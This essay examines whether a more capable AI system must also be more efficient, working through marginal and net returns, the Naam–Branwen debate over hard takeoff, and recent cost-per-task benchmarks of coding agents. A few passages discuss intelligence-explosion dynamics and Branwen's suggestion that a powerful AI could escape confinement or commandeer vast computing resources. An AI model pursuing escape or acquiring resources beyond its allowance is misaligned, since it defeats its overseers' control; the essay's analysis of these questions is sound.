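# Whether a more capable system must also be more efficient: positive, diminishing and negative returns to intelligence

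## The claim, its origin and the terms it needs

*Returns to intelligence* covers what a system gains from becoming more capable and what the added capability requires in energy, computing power or money. The term comes up mostly in debates about artificial intelligence, where the most capable systems are often expensive to build and run. A less expensive system may do less in total but be more efficient, meaning that it does more with each unit of resource. The question is whether the more capable system must be as efficient before it can compete, spread or come to dominate. One answer is that it need not be, because it can sustain itself as long as every addition to its capability brings in more resources than it uses.

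### The worm parable

That answer has its plainest statement in a fable. Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher and essayist, tells it near the end of *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay against critics such as the writer Ramez Naam, who expect problems to grow harder so steeply that extra intelligence will buy little. Two roundworms of the species *C. elegans*, with 302 neurons each, live in a heap of composting manure. They debate whether some creature, a "transworm", could exceed worms by as much as worms exceed bacteria. Crawlviati thinks so and Slimeplicius does not. (The names play on Galileo's *Dialogue*, in which Salviati defends the moving Earth against Simplicio, so the reader knows early on which worm Branwen favours.)

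Slimeplicius points out that mazes get exponentially harder as they get bigger. A "transworm" with 1,000 neurons would use more than three times as much energy as an ordinary worm but solve the problems of worm life only slightly better, and it would struggle to eat and reproduce faster. Evolution has also presumably made worms as clever as is useful in their niche.

Crawlviati immediately concedes that transworms may well be less efficient than worms, getting less out of each bacterium and each cell, but says this does no harm "as long as the diminishing returns don't turn into negative returns". While returns stay positive, the bigger animal can get enough food to meet its needs and keep growing. It might also reach food that worms cannot, by moving from heap to heap. And if it runs a maze twice as fast, it may get all the food at the end rather than just twice as much. Slimeplicius asks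 to see a live transworm and changes the subject, and a week later a property developer buys the farm and a steamroller flattens the heap.

The fable is weak evidence because every reader is a transworm and already knows the answer. It does vividly illustrate that one animal can use far more energy than another and still remake the world they both live in. Roundworms remain among the most numerous animals on Earth, so the transworms' success did not require the roundworms to fail. But Crawlviati's condition is hard to apply as it stands, because "returns" and "negative" can each mean several things.

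### Average, marginal and net

Suppose a unit of resource, such as electricity or computer time, costs 1. System A uses 1 unit and earns 10. System B uses 100 units and earns 300.

*Average efficiency* is total output divided by total resources used. A's is 10 and B's is 3, so B is much less efficient. But B's net gain, which is its output minus the resources it used, is 200, while A's is only 9. Both comparisons are correct, and a good part of the dispute comes from people looking at only one of them.

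The *marginal return* is the extra output from the next unit of resource, and it can change quite differently from the average return. LibreTexts' *Production in the short run*, a textbook section by Douglas Curtis and Ian Irvine, describes a snowboard maker who adds workers to a garage with four workstations. The fourth worker adds 40 boards, the fifth adds 35, and each later worker adds fewer, down to 5 for the tenth. This is an example of *diminishing returns*, where each further unit adds less than the one before but still adds something. An eleventh worker gets in the way of the others, and output falls from 240 boards to 235.

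Average output per worker, however, keeps rising until the sixth worker, because any worker who adds more than the current average raises it. So returns can diminish for a while before average efficiency falls. The law of diminishing returns also assumes that something else stays fixed, in this case the garage and its machines. A maker who could rent a second garage would avoid diminishing returns for a time, which is roughly what Crawlviati means by the other heaps.

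Converting output, such as boards, into money matters for the case of the worms. A textbook chapter from Macmillan shows this conversion with a wheat farm where each worker costs $200 and a bushel sells for $20. The fourth worker adds wheat worth $260, so hiring that worker raises profit by $60. The eighth adds wheat worth only $100, so the farm would be $100 better off without that worker, even though the harvest would shrink. *Net return* is the value of the extra output minus the cost of the resources that produced it. To make the most profit, the farm should keep adding a resource, whether labour, land or machinery, until the last unit adds output worth just what that unit costs.

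This rule supports the part of Crawlviati's claim that is correct. The farm's first worker brings in $380, more than any later one, so a farmer who cared only about output per worker would stop at one and forgo the $60 from the fourth. Anyone who wants the largest total gain is often right to go well past the point of best average efficiency.

There are then two ways for returns to be negative. The *net* return is negative when the extra output is worth less than it costs, as with the farm's eighth worker. The *gross* return is negative when total output falls, as with the eleventh snowboard maker. B can run into both. Its second 100 units add only 90 to its earnings, and a third 100 would lower its earnings by 20:

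| Units B uses | Total earnings | Average efficiency | Earnings added by the last 100 units | Net return on the last 100 units | Total gain after costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 300 | 3.00 | 300 | 200 | 200 |
| 200 | 390 | 1.95 | 90 | −10 | 190 |
| 300 | 370 | 1.23 | −20 | −120 | 70 |

In Crawlviati, the worm says that a transworm with positive returns can pay for the resources it uses. This is true only if "returns" means net returns, with the cost of those resources already subtracted. If B spends another 100 to earn another 90, its gross return is positive, but it becomes 10 poorer as it becomes more capable.

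The last column can be misleading. At 300 units, B still earns 70 more than it spends, although both of its expansions made a loss, because the profit on the first 100 units covers those losses. An overall profit is therefore poor evidence that the latest addition to a system's capability was worth making.

### What "more capable" means, and which resource to count

In this example B counts as more capable because it gets more done in total. Not everyone uses the word *intelligence* that way. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, without considering the resources the agent uses. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines it as how efficiently a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into new skill. On Chollet's definition, a system that became highly skilled through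 a huge amount of practice might not be very intelligent, and a more intelligent system is more efficient in that sense by definition. The worms are arguing about whether a more *capable* system must be more efficient, which this definition leaves open.

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed in 2008 about how to measure intelligence. Yudkowsky had suggested dividing what a mind achieves by the resources it uses. Hanson objected that such a division "makes little sense". He preferred a production function, a formula that relates output to each input, because it shows how output changes as a single input changes. In effect, he wanted to measure marginal returns rather than the average return that Yudkowsky's ratio gives.

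Yudkowsky conceded in his reply, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, that dividing achievement by computation is crude. One mind can work at twice the scale of another and have the same ratio without being equally well designed. But he doubted that dividing marginal output by marginal resource was much less naive, and he thought resources had to count somehow. Otherwise natural selection, which took 3.85 billion years to produce its designs, would look as intelligent as human engineers, who he thought would do far better with the same time and number of experiments. He would settle for ranking minds by how they perform with equal resources.

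A reader's comment under the post points out that nobody knows how either of Yudkowsky's two minds would do with the other's budget. The same problem applies to A and B. The comparison of 10 with 3 is between A at one unit and B at a hundred, so it doesn't show what B would achieve with one unit or whether A could use a hundred at all.

Which system ranks as more efficient can also depend on the resource one counts. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, tests AI models on unfamiliar turn-based environments whose goals they must work out for themselves. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots performance against cost per task, on the view that true intelligence solves problems with minimal resources. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scores 99.9% at a cost of $19,000, and that on 96% of levels it uses fewer actions than the median person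 tested. The model is therefore more efficient than a typical human player when measured in actions, but this doesn't show how it compares in dollars or electricity. The example of A and B uses a single price to represent all such resources, which is convenient but hides the fact that the ranking can differ between them.

### Opportunity cost

The price of 1 a unit does not show the resource's *opportunity cost*, which the economist David Henderson defines as the value of its best alternative use. In his example, a year at a state college costs $12,000, of which the student pays $4,000 and the government pays the rest. If the student could have earned $20,000 in a job that year, the true cost is $32,000.

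Suppose an owner has 100 units of resource and could earn 4 a unit by using them for something else. Running B brings in 300 but means giving up 400, so the owner would do better to switch B off, even though it comfortably covers the price of its resources. If the other use is running a hundred copies of A, the owner gives up 1,000, provided each extra copy still earns 10.

This complication disappears in the perfectly competitive markets of the Macmillan chapter. Every buyer there keeps buying until the last unit is worth exactly its price, so the price already reflects what the resource would add elsewhere. The price can differ from that value when the resource is rationed or when money cannot quickly buy more of it. B may then look profitable at the listed price while tying up a resource that would be worth far more elsewhere.

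### Surviving, growing and outgrowing

Crawlviati's claim runs together three questions: whether B can survive, whether B can grow, and whether B can outgrow A.

Survival is the least demanding standard. B survives if its total earnings cover its total costs, which they do in the example even at 300 units. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) made this the test by which markets select firms. Firms with positive profits survive and those with losses disappear, whether or not anyone has made the largest profit possible. But he also wrote that positive profits come "through relative efficiency", and he compared the market to a race that the fastest runner present wins even if all the runners loaf. Both sides can fairly quote him, because a firm does not have to be as efficient as it could be, but its profit depends on who else is in the market. B would not keep earning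 300 if A's arrival drove down the price of what B sells.

To grow, a system needs a surplus and a profitable way to spend it. At 100 units B has a surplus of 200, but adding another 100 units would lose 10. B can keep running at its present size and accumulate money, but it cannot profitably buy more capability, at least not in the way it has so far. Crawlviati's condition fails at this point, even though B's finances are strong.

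One system outgrows another when its money grows by a larger factor, even if its total gain is smaller. Suppose A starts with 1 unit of money and B with 100, in each case just enough to pay for its resources. After one round, A has 10 and B has 300. B has gained far more, but it has only tripled while A has grown tenfold, so B's share of their combined money has fallen from 99% to just under 97%. Whether A ever catches up depends on how long it can keep up that pace as it gets bigger.

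Economists have not found a general law that efficient firms win out in market competition. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) reviews several models. In one, which holds prices fixed and gives all firms the same technology, the firms with the highest profits have the most to reinvest, grow fastest and end up dominating the market. In another, prices shift as capital moves between firms, which can change the ranking of firms by profit and allow inefficient firms to drive out efficient ones. In a third, firms that maximise the expected value of the dividends they pay out keep too little in reserve, and a run of losses can bankrupt them.

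The worms are partly arguing about different questions. Slimeplicius doubts that a transworm could outgrow regular worms, meaning reproduce faster than they do. Crawlviati answers that it could survive and keep growing.

Crawlviati's supporters argue that positive net returns are enough, because a system that makes a net gain from each addition can acquire more resources. Defenders of efficiency reply that rivals compete for the same limited resources, and that whoever gets more from each unit will end up with them. Others set a higher bar than survival or a net gain. They hold that gains in capability must be large enough to produce, once reinvested, further gains at least as large. Yudkowsky (2013) called this subject "returns on cognitive reinvestment" in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

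## The case that positive returns are enough

The argument about the worms repeats one from 2014. In two posts that year, Naam attacked the idea of a "hard takeoff", in which AIs design successively better AIs until, within days or even seconds, the latest is far beyond anything humans can follow. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, he objects that most interesting problems get harder much faster than they get bigger. In chemistry, for example, a dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s, but exact simulation is still hopeless for anything with more than a few electrons. Even the fastest approximate methods need work proportional to N², the square of the problem's size. If designing a mind is like that, each improved AI will find the next improvement harder.

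### A slip in the arithmetic

In a post quoted in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Naam supposed that designing intelligence is an N² problem and that an AI is twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it. On those assumptions, he concluded, the AI could design a new one "only 70% as intelligent as itself".

Suppose a team with an intelligence of 1 designs an AI with an intelligence of 2. It can't be right that the AI, with twice the team's ability, could design only a system with an intelligence of 1.4. The AI would do better to copy itself, as Branwen points out, because a copy is exactly as intelligent as the original and takes very few resources to make.

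Readers noticed in the comments that Naam had divided by the square root of 2, about 1.41, when he should have multiplied by it, which gives a successor at 2.83. Naam corrected the figures in an updated version of the post, where the AI designs a successor 40% more intelligent than itself, which then designs one 19% more intelligent than itself, "topping out at an overall doubling of its intelligence". He still concludes that there will be no takeoff.

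The slip had turned a diminishing return into a negative gross return, since more intelligence went in and less came out. The corrected version has only diminishing returns, which Crawlviati says do no harm. But it also has a ceiling, and that would be a serious problem for Crawlviati, who expects the transworm to keep improving.

### Where the ceiling comes from

Naam doesn't write out his model, so the one below is a reconstruction that reproduces his corrected figures. It starts from a chart by Paul Baumbart, one of Naam's readers, reproduced in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Baumbart defines intelligence as the ability to do AI research and assumes that a mind at level 1 can create a mind at level 2.

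Suppose designing a mind of level J takes J² units of work. The team, at level 1, can design a mind of level 2, so it must do 4 units of work per round. A mind of level I does I times as much work as the team on the same computers, or 4I units per round, so it can design a mind of level √(4I) = 2√I. The levels run 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and so on, approaching 4. At level 4, a mind does 16 units of work per round, which is just enough to design another mind of level 4.

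Now suppose computing power grows in proportion to intelligence. A mind of level I gets I times as much done on each computer and has I times as many computers, so it does 4I² units of work, enough to design a mind of level 2I. The levels run 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and never converge. Designing intelligence is exactly as hard as before, and only the available computing power has changed. Branwen makes the same objection without algebra: "Naam's argument assumes fixed resources". He points out that one can describe the same curve by how much more computation each doubling of intelligence takes, and then there is no reason to expect a ceiling.

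How much more computation it takes depends on how steeply the difficulty rises. The table shows the reconstruction's ceiling for several budgets, each a multiple of the team's, when the work of designing level J grows as J², J³ or eᴶ.

| Budget per round | Ceiling if work grows as J² | Ceiling if work grows as J³ | Ceiling if work grows exponentially |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
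| 10 | 40 | 8.9 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 400 | 28 | 8.8 |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 89 | 11.3 |

(The exponential column starts above the cubic one because a further level multiplies the work by 2.7 every time, and at the lowest levels the cube rises faster than that.)

A larger budget raises the ceiling in every column, so none of these difficulties sets a limit by itself. But in the last column, multiplying the budget by ten adds only two or three levels. Naam describes the hardest problems the same way in his debate with Dvorsky, *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*: "exponentially more computing power gets you something like linear progress". If the budget grows in proportion to intelligence, the ceiling disappears under J², but it rises only to 8 under J³ and to 5.4 under exponential difficulty. So Branwen's reply answers Naam's own example, but for steeper problems it works only if the budget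 grows much faster than the AI's intelligence.

The ceiling also depends on requiring each mind to finish its successor within one round. If a level-4 mind has the original computers and can keep working, it can design a level 8 in four rounds, and the level 8 can design a level 16 in eight more. That is an average gain of one level per round for as long as the machines keep running, with no ceiling and no takeoff. Removing the deadline therefore weakens Naam's case for a ceiling more than his conclusion about speed.

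He also has a partial defence on the budget. He says Baumbart's curves exclude general hardware improvement over time but include any new hardware the AI designs for itself, so his figures already account for some growth in computing power, though not growth from buying more machines. "No takeoff" can still mean a large increase in intelligence. If the work grew as J to the power 1.1, the reconstruction would converge, but at 2,048 times the team's intelligence.

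Shrinking gains can add up to a finite total or to one that grows without limit, depending on how fast they shrink. The sum 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … never exceeds 2, but 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … eventually passes any number. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the second series to show that an AI whose gains keep shrinking can still improve without limit, given enough rounds.

The same paper warns against reading much into the numbers on an intelligence scale. Chess ratings, for example, are the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, so the same progress can be linear on one scale and exponential on the other. If we square every level in Naam's corrected series, the ceiling rises from 4 to 16, and his AI's total improvement rises from twofold to fourfold. There is still a ceiling, but the model doesn't show how far above human ability it lies in practice. That height matters because,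 as Branwen points out, the writers who first predicted an intelligence explosion cared about where it would stop and never required it to go on for ever.

### The complexity argument in eight steps

A commenter under the blog post *Why I am skeptical of an intelligence explosion* makes an argument similar to Naam's about the work of self-improvement. Designing circuits and managing memory both involve variants of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. That problem is NP-hard, which means roughly that the time needed by every known method guaranteed to find the best answer grows extremely fast with the number of cities. The commenter suspects that designing new hardware and software may therefore quickly hit diminishing marginal returns.

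To answer all such arguments at once, *Complexity no Bar to AI* fills in their missing premises:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are NP-hard or similarly difficult.
2. Nobody can solve such tasks except when they are small.
3. So the best agent will solve only slightly larger ones than the others can.
4. Solving a slightly larger problem earns only a slightly greater reward.
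5. Slightly greater rewards have small consequences in the long run.
6. So an AI that becomes the best agent will have only small long-term consequences.
7. If that is true of each AI, it is true of all of them together.
8. So the arrival of intelligent AIs will have only small consequences in total.

Branwen accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises, but thinks each of the first five is questionable or false.

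He replies to the first that proofs of hardness mostly concern exact answers in the worst case, which people rarely need. Programmers have found the shortest possible tour of as many as 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. This greatly weakens the commenter's worry about circuits. But it also shows one way returns can run out, because a more intelligent planner could barely shorten a route that is already so close to the best.

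Branwen answers the third by pointing to constant factors. Complexity theory describes how the work grows with the size of the problem and, by design, leaves out how fast a given machine does it. Careful programming and specialised chips can speed up a calculation by several orders of magnitude. He says this can let one agent handle problems several times larger than another agent can, even though both face the same complexity limits. That is true for N² problems, where a machine 100 times faster can handle a problem ten times the size. But where each extra item doubles the work, the faster machine can handle only six or seven more items, unless an approximate answer is enough.

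Branwen also argues that brute force is "always an option for a powerful agent". Humans already control a large part of the biosphere's energy, and he notes that companies such as Google and Amazon command millions of processor cores. A fixed budget might limit an AI confined to a single computer, but he doubts that an AI unable to escape could be very intelligent. That seems too quick, because a brilliant employee can be short of money for years, and the employer decides what the computers are used for.

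### Small edges and large prizes

The fourth premise is that rewards are proportional to performance. Branwen replies that a horse can win a race by a fraction of a second, and that in some markets the best competitor takes nearly everything. His most useful example is a shipping company that removes the last 1–2% of inefficiency from its routes. If such a company takes in 100 and spends 97, cutting its costs by 1% raises its profit from 3 to 3.97, or by about a third. A small improvement in planning therefore brings a large return, as long as the computing costs less than 0.97.

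Branwen's example for the fifth premise is chess. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was 2882, and Komodo, probably the strongest chess program in 2016, was rated 3358. The rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−476/400)), or 0.94, per game against Carlsen. Branwen concludes that Komodo would win about 94% of games and about 99.8% of five-game matches.

The second figure is correct if no game ends in a draw. The program then loses the match only if it loses at least three of the five games, which happens about once in 500 matches. But an expected score counts a draw as half a win, so 0.94 needn't mean that the program wins 94% of games. If draws are as common as that score allows, the program wins 88% of games, draws 12% and never loses. It then fails to win a match only if all five games are draws, which happens about once in 38,000 matches. Allowing for draws therefore lowers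 the share of games the program wins but makes it more likely to win the match.

The example is less helpful on small advantages, because a gap of 476 rating points is very large. Small advantages do add up over many games, but slowly. A player who wins 55% of games, with no draws, wins only 59% of five-game matches and about 84% of 101-game matches.

The program's gains also don't compound, since winning the first game doesn't make it stronger in the second. Investment, which Branwen also mentions, is a better illustration. Someone who earns 8% a year and reinvests it all has 59% more after fifty years than someone who earns 7%. But if the extra percentage point comes from computers that cost 1.5% of the fund each year, the cleverer investor ends up poorer, because only the return left after costs compounds.

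Competition also may not make the prize any bigger. If a prize is worth 100 and two rivals each spend 60 on becoming faster, the winner gains 40 and the loser loses 60. Together they have spent 120 to win 100. So even when a small edge wins a large prize, spending to get that edge may not be worth it on average.

### Copies and delays

The seventh premise is that many small effects will add up to a small total. Branwen answers that software can run in many places at once. A world-champion Go player emerges from millions of children after 15 or more years of training, while anyone with a copy of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, can run it on another computer. AIs no more intelligent than people could therefore change the world through their numbers.

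The science fiction writer William Hertling had based his own rebuttal of Naam on this point. He agrees that there will be no hard takeoff, but adds another reason. In his example, the first human-level AI needs 10,000 computers and has 1,000 ideas for improving itself to test. Each idea takes 10 hours of training and 2 hours of tests. Testing them one after another would take 12,000 hours, or 1.4 years, and Hertling thinks an AI that large could not run many tests side by side.

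He expects a "soft takeoff" instead. If computing power doubles every 18 months, an AI that first needed 10,000 computers would need 100 after ten years and one after twenty. By then there could be a population of such AIs. He compares this with chess, where there may be at most a few thousand very strong human players but millions of computers able to run the best programs.

Hertling's delay is another fixed budget. An owner who could rent ten times as many computers would finish the tests in 50 days. Money can't shorten every delay, however. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists feedback loops that take seconds, such as an AI rewriting the software around it, others that take months, such as improving the main training process, and some that take decades, such as replacing today's best chip-making machines. Each probably has some minimum duration, according to the paper, so even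 a rich AI may be unable to shorten the wait below that by spending more.

His soft takeoff scenario also partly supports the view that efficiency matters. An AI that needs 10,000 computers to do the thinking of one person would probably lose money on most jobs. In his story it spreads because the cost of running it falls a hundredfold every decade. A human-level AI could therefore exist for years before its returns covered its costs, and how long that took would depend on its efficiency.

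### A complexity theorist's objections

A complexity theorist who debated the essay with Branwen online accepted the points about constant factors and worst cases, but insisted that many problems are hard both in theory and in practice. Airlines, for example, put a lot of effort into scheduling flights and probably never find the best schedule. Even a computer the size of the galaxy might be unable to work out who would win from a random position in Go with perfect play.

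Branwen didn't think the difficulty of these problems protected anyone from AI. An AI doesn't need to solve Go completely if it can beat every human at it, and humans can't solve the hard problems either. He wasn't satisfied with this reply, because Naam could still say that AIs and humans will get stuck at about the same point. He also needed to claim that one can be far better than the other without solving the problem. Go supports this claim, since programs greatly surpass human players.

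They disagreed more sharply about whether an AI could get around a hard problem. The theorist argued that people could use encryption that even a superintelligent AI couldn't break. Branwen replied that intelligence agencies rarely bother to break good encryption and instead get into the computer at one end, where the message is readable. The theorist answered that this requires access to the device, which people can guard, so the AI is not all-powerful. Both are right, and "more resources" is too vague a category because extra computing power is nearly useless against a good cipher, while physical access to one laptop may be all an attacker needs.

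The theorist also objected that if people need 50 years to build an AI that thinks as fast as they do, that AI might need 100 years to make its own design twice as good, even with much more computing power. Branwen said that work on building such an AI seemed to be going well for a field about 60 years old. That progress is evidence about how soon the first one might arrive, but it doesn't show how quickly the AI could then improve itself. The AI could get positive returns throughout and still improve too slowly to matter for a long time.

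### Earning the next unit

Naam draws evidence from companies as well as mathematics. He calls corporations superhuman intelligences that already try to improve themselves. Intel uses tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then run the software used to design the next ones. This has not led to a takeoff, and the doubling time of computing power has stayed roughly constant.

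The example helps Crawlviati at least as much as it helps Naam. A constant doubling time is exponential growth, and Intel kept up its part in that growth for decades by selling what it made. But other fields have gone the opposite way. In the debate with Dvorsky, Naam also cites "Eroom's Law" (Moore's Law spelled backwards), the exponential slowdown in the development of new drugs. Both industries employ clever people and have access to ever cheaper computers, so these advantages don't guarantee good returns.

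In the cubic column of the table, gross returns stay positive but net returns don't. Suppose that a unit of computing costs 1 per round and that each level of intelligence earns 10. Supporting level 40 then costs 200 and earns 400, while level 80 costs 800 and earns 800. Net returns turn negative beyond level 40, and profit falls from 200 to zero by level 80. Under J², level 80 costs only 20 and earns the same 800.

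Branwen could reply that earnings may rise faster than intelligence, as they do when the winner takes everything. That may be true, but it needs evidence from particular markets and tasks. *Complexity no Bar to AI* concludes that anyone who wants to limit what an AI can do by appeal to computing resources must trace how better algorithms lead to capability, then to performance on real tasks, then to more resources and economic or military results. Someone who claims that the returns will keep paying for themselves has to trace the same chain. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) similarly argues that predictions that self-improving AI will quickly become far more intelligent than people rest on growth assumptions without enough support.

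The growing-budget calculation also assumes that the AI can always buy more computers at the same price. Under J², doubling intelligence each round means doubling the number of computers each round, so the AI needs 1,024 times as many after ten rounds and about a million times as many after twenty. An AI that starts with one machine in a large data centre might find that many, but one that starts with a tenth of the world's computers runs out of computers to buy in the fourth round, even if every earlier purchase has made a profit.

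## The case that efficiency per unit decides

When there are no more computers to buy, an owner can increase output only by getting more out of each one. Defenders of efficiency think owners are usually in a similar position. They argue that many copies of an efficient system will earn more than one large, inefficient system, that people will do the work more cheaply than a wasteful AI, and that physics limits how wasteful a mind can be.

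### A hundred copies of A

In the example of systems A and B, 100 units earn 300 when put into B but would earn 1,000 when put into a hundred copies of A. On those figures, no sensible owner would build B, even though it makes a profit.

*Language Modeling by Language Models* (2025), which is about using AI to design new language models, expresses the same idea as a formula. If an attempt costs c and has a probability r of producing an improvement, a budget of M pays for M/c attempts, which produce rM/c improvements on average. The owner should therefore choose the system with the highest r/c, which is its average efficiency. A bigger budget never changes the choice, because M multiplies both sides of the comparison. The formula can favour an expensive system, since one that costs ten times as much per attempt is still the better choice if it succeeds more than ten times as often. The paper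 uses the formula to defend making a few good attempts over many poor ones.

The argument assumes that every copy earns as much as the first. But if A translates menus, the number of restaurants in town limits demand. Each copy of A makes a net gain of 9, so 23 copies together gain more than B's 200. If there are customers for only 20 copies, they gain 180 between them (assuming the owner doesn't have to pay for the 80 unused units), and B is the better choice. The owner therefore can't work out the earnings of a hundred copies by multiplying 10 by 100. B's market can fill up too, so this doesn't show that B is better in general.

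### One champion against five thousand voters

Adding copies may also fail to help because a task needs one capable mind. Yudkowsky's example is a 1999 chess game that Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, played over the internet against a "World Team". More than 50,000 people took part at least once, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move, guided by four young chess stars and another master. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. By Yudkowsky's count, he had about 10¹⁴ synapses and the team had about 10¹⁸.

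The game is weaker evidence than it sounds. Yudkowsky adds in a footnote that Kasparov was apparently reading the team's forum, so he knew their thinking but they didn't know his. Yudkowsky also thinks the team played far better than its strongest member would have alone, which suggests that having more players helped. The voters were not copies of one good player, and five thousand Kasparovs would have been much harder to beat. The human players had to explain their ideas to one another in words, whereas a team of AIs could copy the best member's skill to all the others.

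*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes a similar point about research. The standard economic model adds all researchers together into a single quantity of research effort. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. His own model divides research into many tasks, all of which are necessary and only some of which AIs can do. People do the rest, and those tasks limit the pace of research.

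In the model, if AIs can do a share α of the tasks, even an unlimited number of copies raises research output to at most (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)) times what people would produce alone. σ measures how easily one task can make up for another, and Tadepalli uses 0.61. With half the tasks automated, the ceiling is 5.9 times the human output. With 90% automated, it is about 370 times. Adding copies brings output closer to the ceiling, but raising the ceiling requires more capable AIs that can do a larger share of the tasks.

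But capability can't replace efficiency either. If the available computers can supply only a tenth as much labour as the human staff, even an AI that can do every task raises output by just a tenth. Tadepalli used data on recent AI progress to simulate whether AI research could keep accelerating with a fixed number of computers and people. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of the simulations. So although his model supports the copying argument's critics on first-year students, it also supports the defenders' view that efficiency is more likely to be in short supply.

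### Cheap runs against strong ones

AI developers face a version of this choice because they can run a cheap model many times for the price of running a strong one once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If each attempt costs c, a budget of M pays for M/c attempts, so the developer should pick the model with the highest value of −log(1 − p)/c and run it until an attempt succeeds. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) recommends this rule for any large enough budget.

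*SWE Atlas* (2026) is a benchmark for coding agents. On its questions about codebases and its test-writing tasks combined, Gemini 3 Flash passes about 15% of tasks at about $0.35 per attempt, while GPT 5.4 passes about 40% at about $1.90. Five attempts by Gemini 3 Flash therefore cost about $1.75, slightly less than one by GPT 5.4. If the attempts were independent and every task equally hard, at least one of the five would pass about 56% of the time, compared with 40% for the single attempt by GPT 5.4.

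Some experiments favor cheap models. In *Scrouting* (2026), the model Kimi K2.5 solved 149 of 266 coding tasks on its own. When a small model first searched the code and passed on what it found, Kimi solved 159, at $0.23 per solved task. Claude Opus 4.6, the best single model in the comparison, solved 158 at $1.27 each. The small model's searches cost less than half a cent per task. *Scrouting* cautions that this parity is specific to these models and tasks, and that a user won't know in advance whether it holds.

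*PROBE* (2026) tested how many bugs coding agents could find out of those that a project's maintainers had fixed in the past. OpenAI's inexpensive GPT-5.6 Luna, set to reason at length, found 17.3% of them for $131. The stronger GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort found fewer, made more false reports and cost over five times as much. At high effort, Sol found 20.8% for $1,185. Luna's own improvement from 5.3% to 17.3% had cost an extra $123, while going from there to Sol's best result costs another $1,054 for 3.5 percentage points. Someone who badly needs those last bugs may still pay, but for most users this is where the net return turns negative. (Each figure comes from a single run, so the exact gap could easily change.)

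The calculation for five cheap attempts assumes that they are independent, but they usually aren't. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that the formula does not describe real agents, whose attempts are correlated. In *Blind Spots* (2026), a small model, Tmax-9B, solved 55.1% of one set of computer tasks on a single attempt. If the formula held, 32 attempts would leave fewer than one task in a hundred billion unsolved. They left 16% unsolved, because some tasks were beyond the model or nearly so.

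Those 32 attempts still solved 84.0% of the tasks, compared with 72.8% for one attempt by the much stronger GLM-5.2. On another set of tasks the two were about level, at 61.8% and 62.3%. Running a weak model many times can therefore make up for a good deal of missing capability. Whether this saves money depends on how many small runs can be bought for the price of one large run. In *Enhancing SLMs for Sustainable Code Optimization in Radio-Astronomy* (2026), a model with 7 billion parameters could write seven Python programs on one chip in the time that a 32-billion-parameter model took to write one on four chips. The same amount of chip time therefore allows 28 small runs for each large one, though the ratio will differ for other pairs of models.

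*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models the general pattern mathematically. At equal budgets, parallel attempts do better until their shared failures pass a threshold. Papers that seem to contradict each other on the value of extra attempts often differ in how often the attempts fail together, or in whether they count the resources the attempts use.

Attempts that don't fail may still repeat each other. *General-purpose LLMs as Constrained Crystal Composition Generators* (2026) had models propose chemical compositions for new crystals. After roughly 3,300 to 4,500 proposals, GPT-5.4-mini had produced more repeats than new promising compositions, and the smaller GPT-5.4-nano reached that point sooner. The full-sized model did much better on large searches, but the small models were good enough and cheaper on narrower ones.

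To be worthwhile, extra attempts also require a reliable way to check the answers, such as a program's tests. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) finds that as a model makes more attempts, the chance that at least one is correct keeps rising, but the accuracy of the most common answer soon stops improving. On some problems the model produces the correct answer but gives a wrong one more often.

Where nobody can check the output, reliability matters more than the occasional success. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 18 models on 507 business tasks, 20 times each. GPT-5.6 Sol was the cheapest per successful attempt, at $0.127, and GPT-6 Astra came eighth. Dividing each model's total cost by the number of tasks it completed all 20 times puts GPT-5.4 first at $6.80, Astra second at $7.45 and Sol third. A company that needs every invoice to be right might therefore choose Astra over Sol,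 even though Sol gets more right per dollar.

*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) tested a combination of the two, a strong model directing cheap helpers, on a benchmark in which agents build whole software projects. Below $0.90 per task, a strong agent with weaker helpers was slightly ahead of the same agent alone. At equal budgets from about $1 to $5, the lone agent led. By the end, the team with weaker helpers had cost 1.7 times as much without scoring any higher. The helpers' low price saved nothing because the strong agent's own bill rose to 1.6 times what it cost to work alone, presumably from directing the helpers and dealing with their output.

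*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) found that running several separate teams of agents and keeping the best result beat both many agents working alone and one big team. The separate teams' lead over the lone agents grew with the compute budget. This method also needs a way to tell which result is best.

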